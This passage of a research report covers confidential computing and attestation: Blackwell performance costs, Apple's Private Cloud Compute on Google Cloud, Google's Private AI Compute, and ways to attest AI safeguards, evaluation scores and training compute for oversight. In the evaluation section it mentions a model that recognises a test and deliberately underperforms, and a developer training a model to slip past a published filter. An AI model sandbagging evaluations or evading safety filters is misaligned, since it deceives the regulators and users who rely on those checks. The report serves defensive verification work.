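CENSUS examined the processor's side of attestation. It rebuilt, from public source code, the Intel program that signs TDX reports, and the hash matched Intel's. It could not do the same for the TDX module, which isolates the virtual machine from the host, so a relying party had to trust Intel for that module's measurement. CENSUS also noted that Intel can certify attestation keys itself, and Trail of Bits made a similar objection about Apple.

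### How much speed confidential computing costs

Running a model in confidential mode now costs a few per cent of its speed on well-configured Blackwell servers, and much more on badly configured ones. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with and without protection on one server with eight B200s:

| Work | Speed lost in confidential mode |
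|---|---|
| One GPU answering requests, with software adapted to confidential mode | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs answering requests with a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs answering requests with the same model | About 3% |
| Answering requests with standard, unadapted software | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic inside the GPU. It mainly slows communication, either between the processor and a GPU or between GPUs, and which of these adds more delay depends on the work and the software. Traffic from the processor slows more when it consists of many separate instructions. Launching one small program on the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid simulated producing one step of a model's output, which needed about 181 launches. With separate launches, the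 step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When they recorded all the launches in advance and sent them as one unit, it took 1.04 times as long.

In Nvidia's own 2026 test, B300s lost between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent of their normal performance when answering requests. The average loss was about 3.9 per cent, and only two of the 14 test settings reached the 98 per cent of normal performance given in the company's headline. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, at 99.8 per cent of normal speed on a B300 and traced the losses to traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU.

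These measurements agree fairly well, but they all come from companies that sell the hardware or services built on it. Tinfoil (2026), another provider of confidential AI services, looked for public benchmarks in June 2026 and found none for Blackwell. Earlier public work had covered Hopper, almost all of it on a single GPU.

Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and Blackwell encrypts that traffic. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 10 to 13 per cent loss in training to this encrypted traffic. At that rate, a 100-day training run would take roughly 11 to 15 days longer. In a reply to another thread on Nvidia's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, someone predicted that encryption would not degrade performance because Blackwell has dedicated hardware for it. Asad and Grunseid measured one server, but a large developer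 would train on thousands of GPUs in many networked servers. They expect transfers between servers to be harder to make efficient in confidential mode, but they did not measure them.

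## Apple's design on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres

A manufacturer's certificate shows that a signing key belongs to a genuine chip, but not where the chip is, who can reach it, or whether someone has fitted hardware beside it that copies passing data. Apple addresses these risks on its own PCC servers by supervising them from the factory onwards. Other companies design and maintain the machines it uses in Google's data centres, so Apple has had to replace part of that supervision.

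### How Apple admits its own servers

Apple outlined the procedure in the June 2024 post that introduced PCC. During manufacture, Apple inventories each server's components and photographs them at high resolution. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch meant to reveal whether anyone has opened the case. When the server reaches the data centre, Apple inspects it again before adding it to the fleet. Several Apple teams cross-check the records, and an outside observer monitors the process.

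These physical checks address a risk that measurements don't detect. If someone on the assembly line soldered on a tiny chip that recorded traffic to the memory, the measurements would stay the same. Apple can compare a suspect server with the images.

A server that passes receives the certificate that iPhones require. Apple issues the certificates in signing ceremonies, which are scripted sessions that staff from three separate Apple teams must attend. It keeps the certificate authority, the system that signs the certificates, offline. The signing keys are in hardware security modules, devices that sign data without releasing the key. One ceremony may cover thousands of nodes, so a software toolkit carries out most of the work:

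1. The staff confirm that they are using an approved version of the toolkit.
2. The toolkit runs five validation checks on each node. During provisioning it also asks the node for measurements of its running software and compares them with the approved values in the transparency log.
3. Apple generates a signing request for each node that passes all five checks.
4. The offline certificate authority signs the requests.

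Further controls confirm that the hardware security modules have issued no certificates outside a ceremony, which makes it harder for an insider to forge a node.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over this process for the period 31 July 2024 to 31 July 2025 and issued its opinion on 4 February 2026. Apple commissioned the examination, which follows SOC 3, a standard format for summarising an auditor's opinion of a service company's controls. A newer report, Ernst & Young's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), covers 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. Both times the firm concluded that the controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that Apple had kept its commitments. Together the two periods cover 21 months without a gap.

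These opinions are good evidence against a single dishonest employee, who would need help from two other teams. They are weaker evidence against a decision by Apple itself, because a certificate requires the participation of Apple employees only, not of the outside observer.

The auditors also left out several matters that a user might expect them to cover:

- They gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. A node could hold a valid certificate and run a poor model, or a different model from the one Apple advertises, without affecting the result.
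- They did not examine Apple's wider programme for managing cybersecurity risk.
- They did not test physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, three companies that house some of Apple's nodes. Apple expects these companies to review access to their buildings every quarter and to keep camera footage for 90 days, and it reads their own audit reports once a year.

Ernst & Young wrote its February report for Apple, members of Apple's Security Research Device Program, and Apple's enterprise customers. According to a notice at the front, no one else may rely on it, which excludes most of the people whose data PCC handles.

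Apple had already placed PCC nodes in buildings run by three other companies, so the common description of the original system as running entirely in data centres under Apple's control needs qualifying. In June 2026 Apple also gave up making the chips and owning the servers.

### From Apple's chips to Nvidia's, Intel's and Google's

Apple built its newest AI models with Google, using the technology behind the Gemini models. Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud for the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and agents that use tools. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the platform from Google's side. Nvidia Blackwell GPUs run the models, and Intel processors with TDX run the confidential virtual machines. Titan, a security chip that Google designs and installs across its fleet, is the root of trust for the start-up process. Engineers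 from Apple and Google jointly wrote the open-source host stack, the software that runs underneath the virtual machines.

Apple counts every layer as part of the trusted computing base, including the firmware, the host, the virtual machine's operating system and the applications. It requires every layer to be published and allows no privileged access to any of them. Apple does not rely on the processor alone to keep the host out of the virtual machine, because someone who controls the host may still learn something from side channels, such as how long an operation takes.

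If this works as Apple describes, a Google administrator cannot log in to a PCC host, and an altered host no longer matches the published software. An attacker would have to get past both the host's restrictions and Intel's protection to read prompts from a virtual machine. The drawbacks are that reviewers have more code to read and each update to the host becomes an update to PCC.

These servers lack Apple's Secure Enclave, so the private keys for decrypting iPhone requests must be stored elsewhere. Apple puts the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no input from outside. Another process, isolated from the rest, is the first to read each request's network data, so an attacker who used a malformed request to exploit a bug in that process would not reach the keys. The node also frequently restarts the software that runs the model, which limits how long an attacker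 could remain there.

Apple's control over physical access is harder to replace. Google's staff can reach the machines, and confidential computing is not guaranteed to withstand long, invasive attacks on a chip. Apple could reduce this risk on its own servers by knowing each one's history, and it keeps a ledger for Google's.

### The hardware ledger

A certificate from Intel or Nvidia is valid whether the chip is in Google's data centre or on an attacker's workbench. Suppose an attacker buys a server with the same type of processor and GPU that Google uses and extracts its attestation keys after months of laboratory work. The attacker could then sign reports that name a logged PCC release while the server runs other software. The signatures would be valid, and neither manufacturer would revoke its certificates until it learned that the keys had been extracted.

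Apple keeps an append-only hardware ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet to reduce the risk of supply chain attacks. A verifier that requires machines to be in the ledger will reject an unlisted server on an attacker's workbench. The attacker then has to extract keys from a listed machine, which means getting into a Google data centre or intercepting a machine on its way in or out.

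The record also helps after a breach. If Apple later learned that a processor had leaked its keys, it could not quietly remove the processor from the ledger and claim that it had never served users. A dated entry would also show how long the machine had been in the fleet, and so roughly how many requests it could have exposed.

How much the ledger proves depends on who writes the entries. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* describes it as Apple tracking every physical component independently of Google's attestation, which is a stronger claim than Apple's own. Someone has to confirm that a machine with a certain identity has arrived untampered with, and Apple did not say in its announcement whether its own staff or Google's do this. If Google supplies the information, the ledger prevents Google from changing its account later but not from giving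 a false one at the start.

Apple also did not say whether the iPhone checks the ledger the way it checks the software log. If only Apple's systems check it, the ledger protects Apple from its suppliers, and users have to trust Apple to do the checking.

Some hardware, such as a probe clipped to the lines between the processor and its memory, has no identity to record, so a machine with such a probe would have the same ledger entry as a clean one. Apple addresses this on its own servers with the factory images and the tamper switch, but it mentioned no equivalent for Google's servers when it announced the ledger.

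### What one compromised vendor could do

Apple's other addition addresses the risk of leaving all the attestation keys with one company, which, as a Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) pointed out, somebody could compel to share access. For any component that an attacker could use to leak user data, Apple now bases its software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. In simplified form, the verifier accepts a machine only if

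Verify(*A*, *s*ₐ) and Verify(*B*, *s*ᵦ) both succeed, and *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ are consistent with the same logged release.

Here *s*ₐ is the statement that vendor *A*'s hardware signed about the software, and *s*ᵦ is vendor *B*'s. Someone who steals *A*'s key can write anything in *s*ₐ but cannot change *s*ᵦ.

Apple did not specify in its announcement which vendor covers which component. A plausible arrangement is that Titan measures the firmware and the host, the host starts only virtual machines that Apple has approved, and Intel's processor measures the virtual machine. Under this arrangement, the effect of a compromise would depend on which vendor was compromised.

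Someone who stole Intel's signing keys could forge a report identifying a virtual machine that copies prompts as a logged release. The stolen keys would not be enough to start that virtual machine on a listed server, because the thief would also need an altered host, and Titan would report the alteration.

A fault in the processor itself is more serious, because the processor has to decrypt the virtual machine's memory to work on it. If its design contained a back door, it could leak that data while running the right software, and two accurate statements about the software would not prevent this. InfoQ concludes that compromising a single vendor is not enough to break the chain of verification, but this is true only for false statements about software, which are all that Apple's rule covers.

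A dishonest Google could make Titan attest that an altered host is genuine. Intel's processor would still encrypt the virtual machine's memory and report its real contents, so Google could not read the prompts or substitute its own software. It could observe the timing and volume of traffic and switch machines off. But Google has unlimited time with the hardware, and a weakness in TDX would be enough to defeat Intel's protections without Intel's cooperation.

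On 11 August 2026, Google Cloud reported a vulnerability in Intel's TDX firmware and said that work on it was under way. The notice does not mention PCC. If a flaw of this kind let a host read a protected virtual machine, users would depend on the host and on Google, without the protection of a second vendor, until Intel's fix was in place.

The Nvidia GPU holds prompts in readable form while it runs the model. It also measures its own firmware, so someone who controlled Nvidia's keys could sign firmware that leaks prompts but reports normal measurements. Apple's rule would require another vendor's hardware to check the GPU's firmware from outside, but Apple has not explained how it does this.

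An attacker would still need to get the leaked prompts out of the data centre. The GPU could write them to memory that the host can read, but the published host software would not collect them, so the attacker would also need an accomplice or a bug on the host. The GPU could also hide prompts in the timing of its replies, which would be harder to rule out.

None of the three vendors could add a release of its own to those that iPhones accept.

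The value of a second vendor also depends on how independent it really is. Let *p* be the chance that, in a given year, an attacker gains the ability to forge one vendor's statements, and let *c* be the chance of a single event that compromises both vendors. The chance of losing both in the same year is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*²

If *p* is 2 per cent and *c* is zero, the result is 0.04 per cent. If *c* is 0.5 per cent, it is about 0.54 per cent, more than 13 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared event. These figures are invented, but a shared event is easy to imagine, because Intel, Nvidia and Google are all American companies and one government could send orders to all of them.

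### What is running, and what Apple has only promised

Apple wrote in June that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections throughout the summer preview period". The servers were handling requests by then or soon afterwards. Nvidia wrote at the time of the announcement that PCC was now using its GPUs for confidential inference. By 6 July, Apple was asking users' permission before sending data to Google's servers, both in the preview of iOS 27 and in iOS 26, the version then in general use (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*).

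So the change had reached some apps on ordinary users' phones while Apple was still describing the protections as incomplete. Apple may have held back sensitive features until the protections were ready, but it did not publish a timetable that would let anyone check. "Preview" is also a poor description of iOS 26.

According to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026), what Apple describes as its most capable cloud model was running on Nvidia processors in Google Cloud in November, and Apple's new version of Siri had been in beta since September.

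| Part of the design | Apple's position in June 2026 | Evidence by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests processed on Nvidia GPUs in Google Cloud | Starting with new Apple Intelligence features | Running |
| The complete set of protections | To arrive gradually over the summer | No public sign that Apple has declared it complete |
| Hardware ledger and two independent vendors | Apple describes both as in use | Apple's word |
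| Security Guide | Update later in 2026 | The contents list from July has no chapter on Google Cloud or Nvidia |
| Access to live nodes for researchers | Programme details later in 2026 | No public sign of the details |
| Audit of how machines join the fleet | Not mentioned | Both SOC 3 reports describe only nodes with Apple's own chips |

It is therefore unclear whether the full protections now apply. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that they don't, because Apple never promised to announce the end of the summer phase and has until the end of the year to update the guide. But the system is already processing people's requests, and outsiders can't yet test Apple's main claims about Google's machines. Apple gave some outsiders early access before the public launch of its original servers.

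According to the contents list that ConductAtlas recorded, the guide's chapter on the hardware root of trust describes custom-built server hardware. That fits Apple's own machines but not Google's, so the guide has to change. A useful update would name the two vendors behind each component, give the format of a ledger entry, and explain who checks the entries.

### What critics have objected to

In June 2026, flyingpenguin's security blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* argued that Apple had repeated its old privacy promise after removing the hardware it depended on. The post also correctly said that Apple's builds are not reproducible, but this was equally true of PCC on Apple's own chips, and Apple has promised to publish the binaries for Google's servers as well.

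The post makes a better point about WhatsApp's AI service, which it says uses the same hardware stack. According to flyingpenguin, Trail of Bits audited the service and rated eight findings as high severity. In each case, a machine could pass attestation even though the measurement was incomplete. The post acknowledges that Trail of Bits blamed how Meta had built and deployed its system, so the findings are not evidence of a fault in Apple's code.

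Such systems tend to fail when the builder forgets to measure something, as with the flaw Selmanaj found on Apple's own platform. PCC on Google Cloud has more layers from more companies, so there are more places where a file could go unmeasured. Apple is right to treat every layer as measured and public, but the success of this approach depends on details that outsiders have yet to see.

Jonathan Sandhu, a defence and enterprise systems architect quoted by InfoQ, thinks that Apple moved for commercial reasons, because it needed Google's models, and then engineered a way to protect its reputation for privacy. He may be right, but Apple's motive does not weaken the protections. He also asks a harder question, which is what happens when a government makes a demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. He notes that Apple has fought such demands in court, while Google has a different history.

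If the design works, Google has little user data to give a government. Requests arrive encrypted and without the user's IP address, and Google has no keys to read them. A government could instead order Google to let government technicians access certain machines. Their physical work on a server need not leave any public record, whereas forcing Apple to approve a harmful release would leave a permanent entry in the public log. The move to Google therefore adds a less visible way for governments to reach user data, although target diffusion would still make it hard to choose whose requests a machine received.

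Location is a separate problem for organisations that must keep data in one country. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asks what evidence shows where a request was processed, and whether apps in regulated industries can rely on data staying in one region. An attestation identifies the software and the chip but not their location. The hardware ledger could provide this information if each entry recorded a machine's location and the user's device could read it. InfoQ notes that Apple and Google have not disclosed which Google Cloud regions PCC uses.

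### Google's Private AI Compute

Google runs a service for its own users that closely resembles PCC in most ways. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes servers that process sensitive data with Gemini models and give administrators no access, third-party relays that hide IP addresses, and anonymous tokens. Confidential virtual machines on AMD processors handle part of the work, and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, run the models.

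| | PCC on Apple silicon | PCC on Google Cloud | Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Apple | Nvidia, Intel and Google | Google and AMD |
| Buildings | Apple and housing companies | Google | Google |
| Company that approves the software | Apple | Apple | Google |
| Outside examination | Two SOC 3 reports on provisioning | Not covered by those reports | Security review in 2025 and a later audit |

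Google makes the TPUs, the Titan root of trust and the software, and runs the data centre, so no second vendor vouches for these machines as one does in Apple's design. In the 2025 version, an internal Google service compared each server's attestation with Google's internal reference values and gave a secret key to servers that passed. Phones communicated only with servers that could prove they held this key. The phone therefore relied on Google's comparison, whereas an iPhone itself compares the evidence with the public log. Google did publish hashes of its server programs in a ledger before the programs handled any traffic.

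NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the system between April and September 2025, using ten consultants and 100 person-days. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the firm found that the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal a user's identity under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users makes the signal hard to pick out.

Google has since moved closer to Apple's arrangement. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reported in September that Google had published the results of an independent audit and a tamper-proof record of its server software. Users' devices will be able to confirm that the software is authentic before sending personal data.

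The same announcement included a plan to keep users' context between sessions, which until then the service had erased when a task ended. Google would store the context in encrypted form, and only the user's devices would hold the keys. During a session, a protected server would decrypt the context, use it, and encrypt it again. This would protect the stored data from Google's administrators, but a harmful software release could read everything the service had stored about a person, not just the requests it handled, as soon as that person's device unlocked the data.

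## Which claims about AI could be attested this way

PCC and Google's Private AI Compute both produce evidence of which software a server has loaded. An overseer of AI developers would also want to know what happens after loading, such as which model answered a question, how it scored on a safety test, or how much computing went into training it. The hardware measures none of these by itself.

Attestation can still cover some of them indirectly. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method. A measured program *f* takes a public input *x* and a secret input *s*, and produces a result *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). It then has the hardware sign H(*x* ‖ *r*) together with its own measurement. The signature shows that this exact program reported this result, and anyone who has read *f* can judge whether its reports are accurate.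 Outsiders don't have to see *s*, which could be a secret model's weights. A run record is an entry of this kind, which a measured program makes about its own work.

| Claim | Evidence | Does attestation support it? |
|---|---|---|
| This software ran | Measurement of the image, matched to a log entry | Directly |
| These model weights were used | The program hashes the weights as it loads them | With a run record |
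| This evaluation gave this score | The test program records hashes of the weights and questions beside the score | With a run record |
| A required safeguard was active | Measurement of an image that contains the safeguard | Directly for the server, with a run record for a particular answer |
| This training run used so much compute | Running totals from every chip that took part | With run records from all of them, which nobody yet collects at scale |
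| No other run took place | None that a machine could sign | No |

The run records can be trusted only as far as someone has checked the program that writes them. No record could establish the last claim. A machine can sign a statement about its own work, but that statement is not evidence about a machine in another building, and a log of declared runs is complete only if the developer declares them all.

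### A required safeguard on one server

Suppose a law requires public chatbots to pass every answer through a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons. A company runs its chatbot on one server with an Intel processor and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. It keeps the chatbot's weights secret but will publish everything else as one software image, which includes the operating system, the GPU driver, the program that runs the model, and the filter, itself a small AI model.

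1. An outside reviewer reads the source code, builds the image, and gets the same hash as the company. She confirms that every answer goes through the filter and that no setting can turn it off. There is no cryptographic evidence of anything yet, only one person's judgement about one exact image.
2. The company enters the image's hash in a public log, and the reviewer adds a signed statement about the same hash. The company can no longer deny having released this image. The log entry does not show that any server runs it.
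3. The server boots the image in a confidential virtual machine. The processor measures the firmware, and its registers record the kernel, the settings, and a hash of the file system that holds the driver, the program and the filter. Outsiders have still learned nothing, because nobody has asked the processor for a report.
4. The program copies the chatbot's weights *W* into protected memory, hashes them there, and extends a runtime register with the result. If it hashed the file on disk and then read the file again to load it, the host could swap the file between the two reads. The program should also accept only weight files that contain nothing but numbers, because some common formats can carry code that runs on loading.
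5. The overseer sends a nonce. The virtual machine returns the processor's report and the GPUs' reports, bound together, with a public key that it has just created. The overseer checks the certificates, finds the image in the log, and compares the register with the value it expects for *W*. It now knows that a genuine machine booted the reviewed image and loaded weights with that hash. It does not know what those weights do, or whether someone has exploited a bug in the image since the server started.
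6. The virtual machine signs each prompt and answer with the matching private key. A user who keeps a signed answer can show that it came from this machine, and therefore that the reviewed image handled it.

Jin and colleagues built a version of the last step in which the hardware produces a fresh signature for each answer. They ran AI agents on ordinary processors in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, another form of confidential computing. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took about 5. Verification failed every time they changed a line of the safeguard's code, a byte of the attestation, or the text of the answer. Generating answers and running the safeguards took 25 to 38 per cent longer than without the protection.

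The prototype's safeguards called AI models on outside services over the internet, so the attestation covered the code that called Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, but not the computer that ran the classifier. The B200 server closes this gap because the filter is part of its measured image.

Neither design shows that the filter works. In Jin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent of the unsafe material, and 41 per cent of what it flagged was harmless. If the chatbot's filter missed the same share and the model wrote 1,000 dangerous answers, about 460 would reach users, each with valid proof that the filter had run. A dishonest company could get more past the published filter by studying it and training its secret model to phrase answers in ways it misses. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising such evidence as proof of safety. They want the research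 community to decide which safeguards count as best practice, since few users can judge a filter by reading its code.

A regulator could go further and require the filter to reach a certain score on a test the company has not seen. The score would then be another claim to check.

### Test scores that neither side can fake

Such scores already matter in law. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The European Commission can run its own evaluations, but the routine evidence is the provider's own documentation. Attested scores would show which model the provider tested and which questions it used.

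Outside testing is awkward because both sides have secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers want to protect their systems, while evaluators have to keep their questions private or the test loses its value. Tinfoil says even the size of a model's weights can be sensitive. In its proposed "verifiable clean room", the auditor supplies the test, the developer supplies the weights, and neither sees the other's material.

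Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a system of this kind. A protected machine boots from a public image, creates a key pair, and publishes an attestation of both the image and the public key. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation and encrypt their material to that key. The machine runs the test in a sandbox, which stops malicious code in the test or the model from interfering with the rest, and releases a single overall result. The hardware then signs, in simplified form:

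Sign(image, H(weights), H(test code), H(questions), score)

This record goes into a transparency log. When the developer later offers the model to the public, another protected machine fetches the record and loads the weights only if their hash matches. Each answer comes with evidence that links it to the model and its score, so a user could later show a regulator that an audited model had given a bad answer.

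The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on ordinary processors in Nitro Enclaves. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected Nvidia GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but according to its price table that figure is for an ordinary processor without protection, and protection multiplies that cost by a further 2.2. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to cost about five times as much as unprotected inference. That estimate now looks pessimistic, since Asad and Grunseid measured losses of only a few per cent on a well-configured Blackwell server.

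An authentic score can still mislead. To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues stored its weights at lower precision, and it answered 51.4 per cent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full-precision model on the GPU. Their protocol can attest that the reduced model came from the full one, but the score still applies only to the reduced one. They also asked only 500 questions per test, which gives a sampling error of about 4 points either way. The hardware would also sign a score based on ten questions, or the score of a model that recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

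A developer might run a test several times and publish only the best result. The opening attestation offers a defence against this, because the machine publishes it before receiving anything from either side. If every opening attestation went into the log, an abandoned test would appear there as a start without a result.

The first trials on GPUs used nothing secret. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, ran a pilot on Nvidia H100s. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the test, in which an open model stood in for Anthropic's own and answered questions from a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and describes the pilot as useful for finding remaining problems with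 security and ease of use.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot that tested a Gemini Flash Lite model while keeping both the model's weights and the benchmarks confidential. Its partners were OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the auditing organisation AVERI and the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. Google called this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of "frontier class", although Flash Lite is not its most capable model. A company may be more reluctant to load the weights of its best model into a machine that outsiders have helped to set up. NIST, the American standards institute, is also working with OpenMined on private evaluation and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

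### Adding up the compute behind a model

The AI Act also presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic on a chip. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, a standard estimate is

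compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A measured training program could therefore support the provider's compute figure with a short record of the model's size, the number of tokens processed, and hashes of the initial and final weights.

A claim about a training run has to include the hash of the starting weights. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares several unrelated runs when each one continues the last. If the starting hash of one run equals the final hash of another, the overseer can add them together. The same paper warns that a developer with its own data centre could claim to spend 80 per cent of its compute on serving users while using the whole facility for one training run.

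Large runs also use thousands of chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that trusted output from a single chip may be of little use to an auditor. In April 2026, Ansari judged confidential computing suitable for bounded tasks on a single GPU because it did not yet cover several GPUs at once. Blackwell has since raised that limit to a server of eight GPUs, which is still a tiny part of a large cluster.

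*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to solve this with a trusted "guarantee processor" for each AI chip. Whenever the chip passes on an intermediate result, the processor attaches a receipt stating how much computation went into it. The next chip's processor adds that chip's computation to the total, and an auditor can follow the receipts from the finished weights back to the random numbers that training started from.

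If each receipt gave only a total, adding the totals could count the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 10 units of work and sends its result to chips B and C, which do 5 units each. Chip D then combines their results, doing 1 more unit. The true total is 21, but B and C would each have a total of 15, and D would have 31 because A's work is counted twice. The receipts therefore have to identify each source. *Technical Options* estimates that a log of one million separate sources would take about 30 megabytes, which is tiny compared with the weights. The obstacle is that the design needs new hardware for every chip.

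The training data raises a similar problem. Training programs read their data in random order from storage that the operator controls, and an ordinary hash changes with the order. *PAL*M* (2026), a prototype for Intel TDX and Nvidia's H100, uses an incremental multiset hash instead. In simplified form, the program hashes each record *x* separately and adds the results:

M = h(*x*₁) + h(*x*₂) + … + h(*x*ₙ) (mod a large number)

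The sum doesn't depend on the order in which the data is read, so the program can update it as it reads and compare the final value with the one on file for the declared dataset. The signed evidence then covers the data as well as the configuration of the processor and the GPU.

Many GPUs have no confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a way to use them for training that must satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much a model reveals about any one training record. A protected processor keeps the model's state, sends the heavy calculation to an ordinary GPU, and recomputes randomly chosen parts of the work. An overseer could check a declared training run the same way. If the processor recomputed 1 per cent of the steps and the operator had falsified 500 of them, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. With only ten false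 steps, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

These checks cover only the work that the GPU returns. If the same GPU were also used for an undeclared model at night, every recomputed step would still be correct.

### Ruling out a hidden run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made an early proposal for ruling out undeclared training runs. It would account for everything the chips had done, so that an undeclared run would leave a gap. The firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. For every model it trained, the developer would keep a transcript containing the training data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, ask the developer to match each snapshot to a transcript, and check that retraining from the transcript would have produced that snapshot.

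Inspectors need to check only a small sample of chips if the forbidden run is large. If the run used 5 per cent of a developer's chips and inspectors chose 100 chips at random, they would have about a 99.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of picking at least one chip involved, however many chips the developer owned. The same inspection would usually miss a run on 0.1 per cent of the chips.

In this scheme, attestation shows only that each chip runs the firmware that saves the snapshots. Concluding that no forbidden training run took place also depends on the inspectors' sampling, the transcripts, and a count of all existing chips, which Shavit proposed to obtain by monitoring the supply chain. Shavit presented the scheme as an unfinished design with open problems, including how to prove that a transcript produced a given set of weights without showing inspectors the secret data.

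### Code that only inspectors can read

The chatbot company could publish its serving software because its main secret was the weights. Training code is harder to publish because it contains methods that rivals would like to copy. But a log entry needs only a hash, so the developer can log the hash of its training image and deposit the image itself with an escrow agent, an independent body that keeps it for authorised inspectors. If the training servers attest to the same hash, an inspector can hash the deposited image to confirm that she is reading the software the servers loaded.

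Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues designed the Code Transparency Service at Microsoft to handle private code. Unlike Apple's log, which records whatever Apple releases, the service checks each entry against a published policy before accepting it. The policy can require the provider to deposit the build files somewhere it doesn't control, where auditors can read them. Under such a policy, a provider would have to deposit its training code before logging it, which would avoid a gap like the 90 days in which Apple can run a release that outsiders can't yet read.

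The service can also connect source code to the compiled image without publishing either. The developer compiles the code inside a protected machine, which signs a statement containing hashes of the source and the image. An inspector can then read the source and trust that it produced the image. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues tried this on several open-source projects, including Triton, a server program for running AI models, and had to change only a few lines of build instructions. Their prototype could accept 1,550 entries a second, while 10,000 training servers each logging a run record every minute would produce about 167 a second.

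Receipts from the service can also prove that an entry was still the latest in its series the day before, which a plain inclusion proof cannot show.

The Internet Engineering Task Force published a general standard for such logs, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026) allows an issuer to sign and register the hash of a document that is too large or too sensitive to send to the log. An issuer can register the same statement with several logs, so two countries that don't trust each other could each run one and require entries in both. Different issuers can also make statements about the same item, even conflicting ones, so a developer, a chip maker and an inspector could all comment on one training image.

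In the SCITT standard, Birkholz and colleagues write that registration proves only that an issuer made a statement, since issuers can lie or register some statements and withhold others. They advise rejecting any statement without a receipt from a trusted log, much as an iPhone rejects a server whose software isn't logged.

Microsoft now sells a service on this model, called Signing Transparency. According to Microsoft, it is generally available but covers only four of the company's own security services, including itself. An outside firm, IOActive, assessed it between April and June 2025. A log entry can list the source code version, the build settings and the expected measurements. According to Microsoft's instructions for auditors, verification checks an entry's integrity but not its contents, so reading the code is a separate job here too.

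Hashes can themselves leak information. If a file is short or widely available, anyone can identify it from its logged hash by hashing likely candidates until one matches. A developer can prevent this by adding a file of random data to the image and sharing that file only with the inspectors. A log of weight hashes would still show rivals how often a company changes its model and whether two of its products use the same one. Birkholz and colleagues warn that even a log that stores only hashes can reveal the order in which an organisation built and released its software.

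Keeping the image from the public has a larger drawback. Selmanaj found PCC's start-up flaw because he could run the published software. With an escrowed image, only the inspectors could have found that flaw, and there may be very few of them. Outsiders would not know whether the inspectors had read the code carefully or at all. Signed reviews in the log would at least show which images nobody had opened.

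Accusations would also be harder to test. Anyone who found a harmful feature in Apple's published software could show it to others. An inspector who found one in escrowed training code might be breaking the law by describing it, and if she described it anyway, the developer could deny it. The logged hash would then help, because a court or a laboratory that both sides accept could use it to confirm that it was examining the right file.

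## Where Apple's case differs from AI governance

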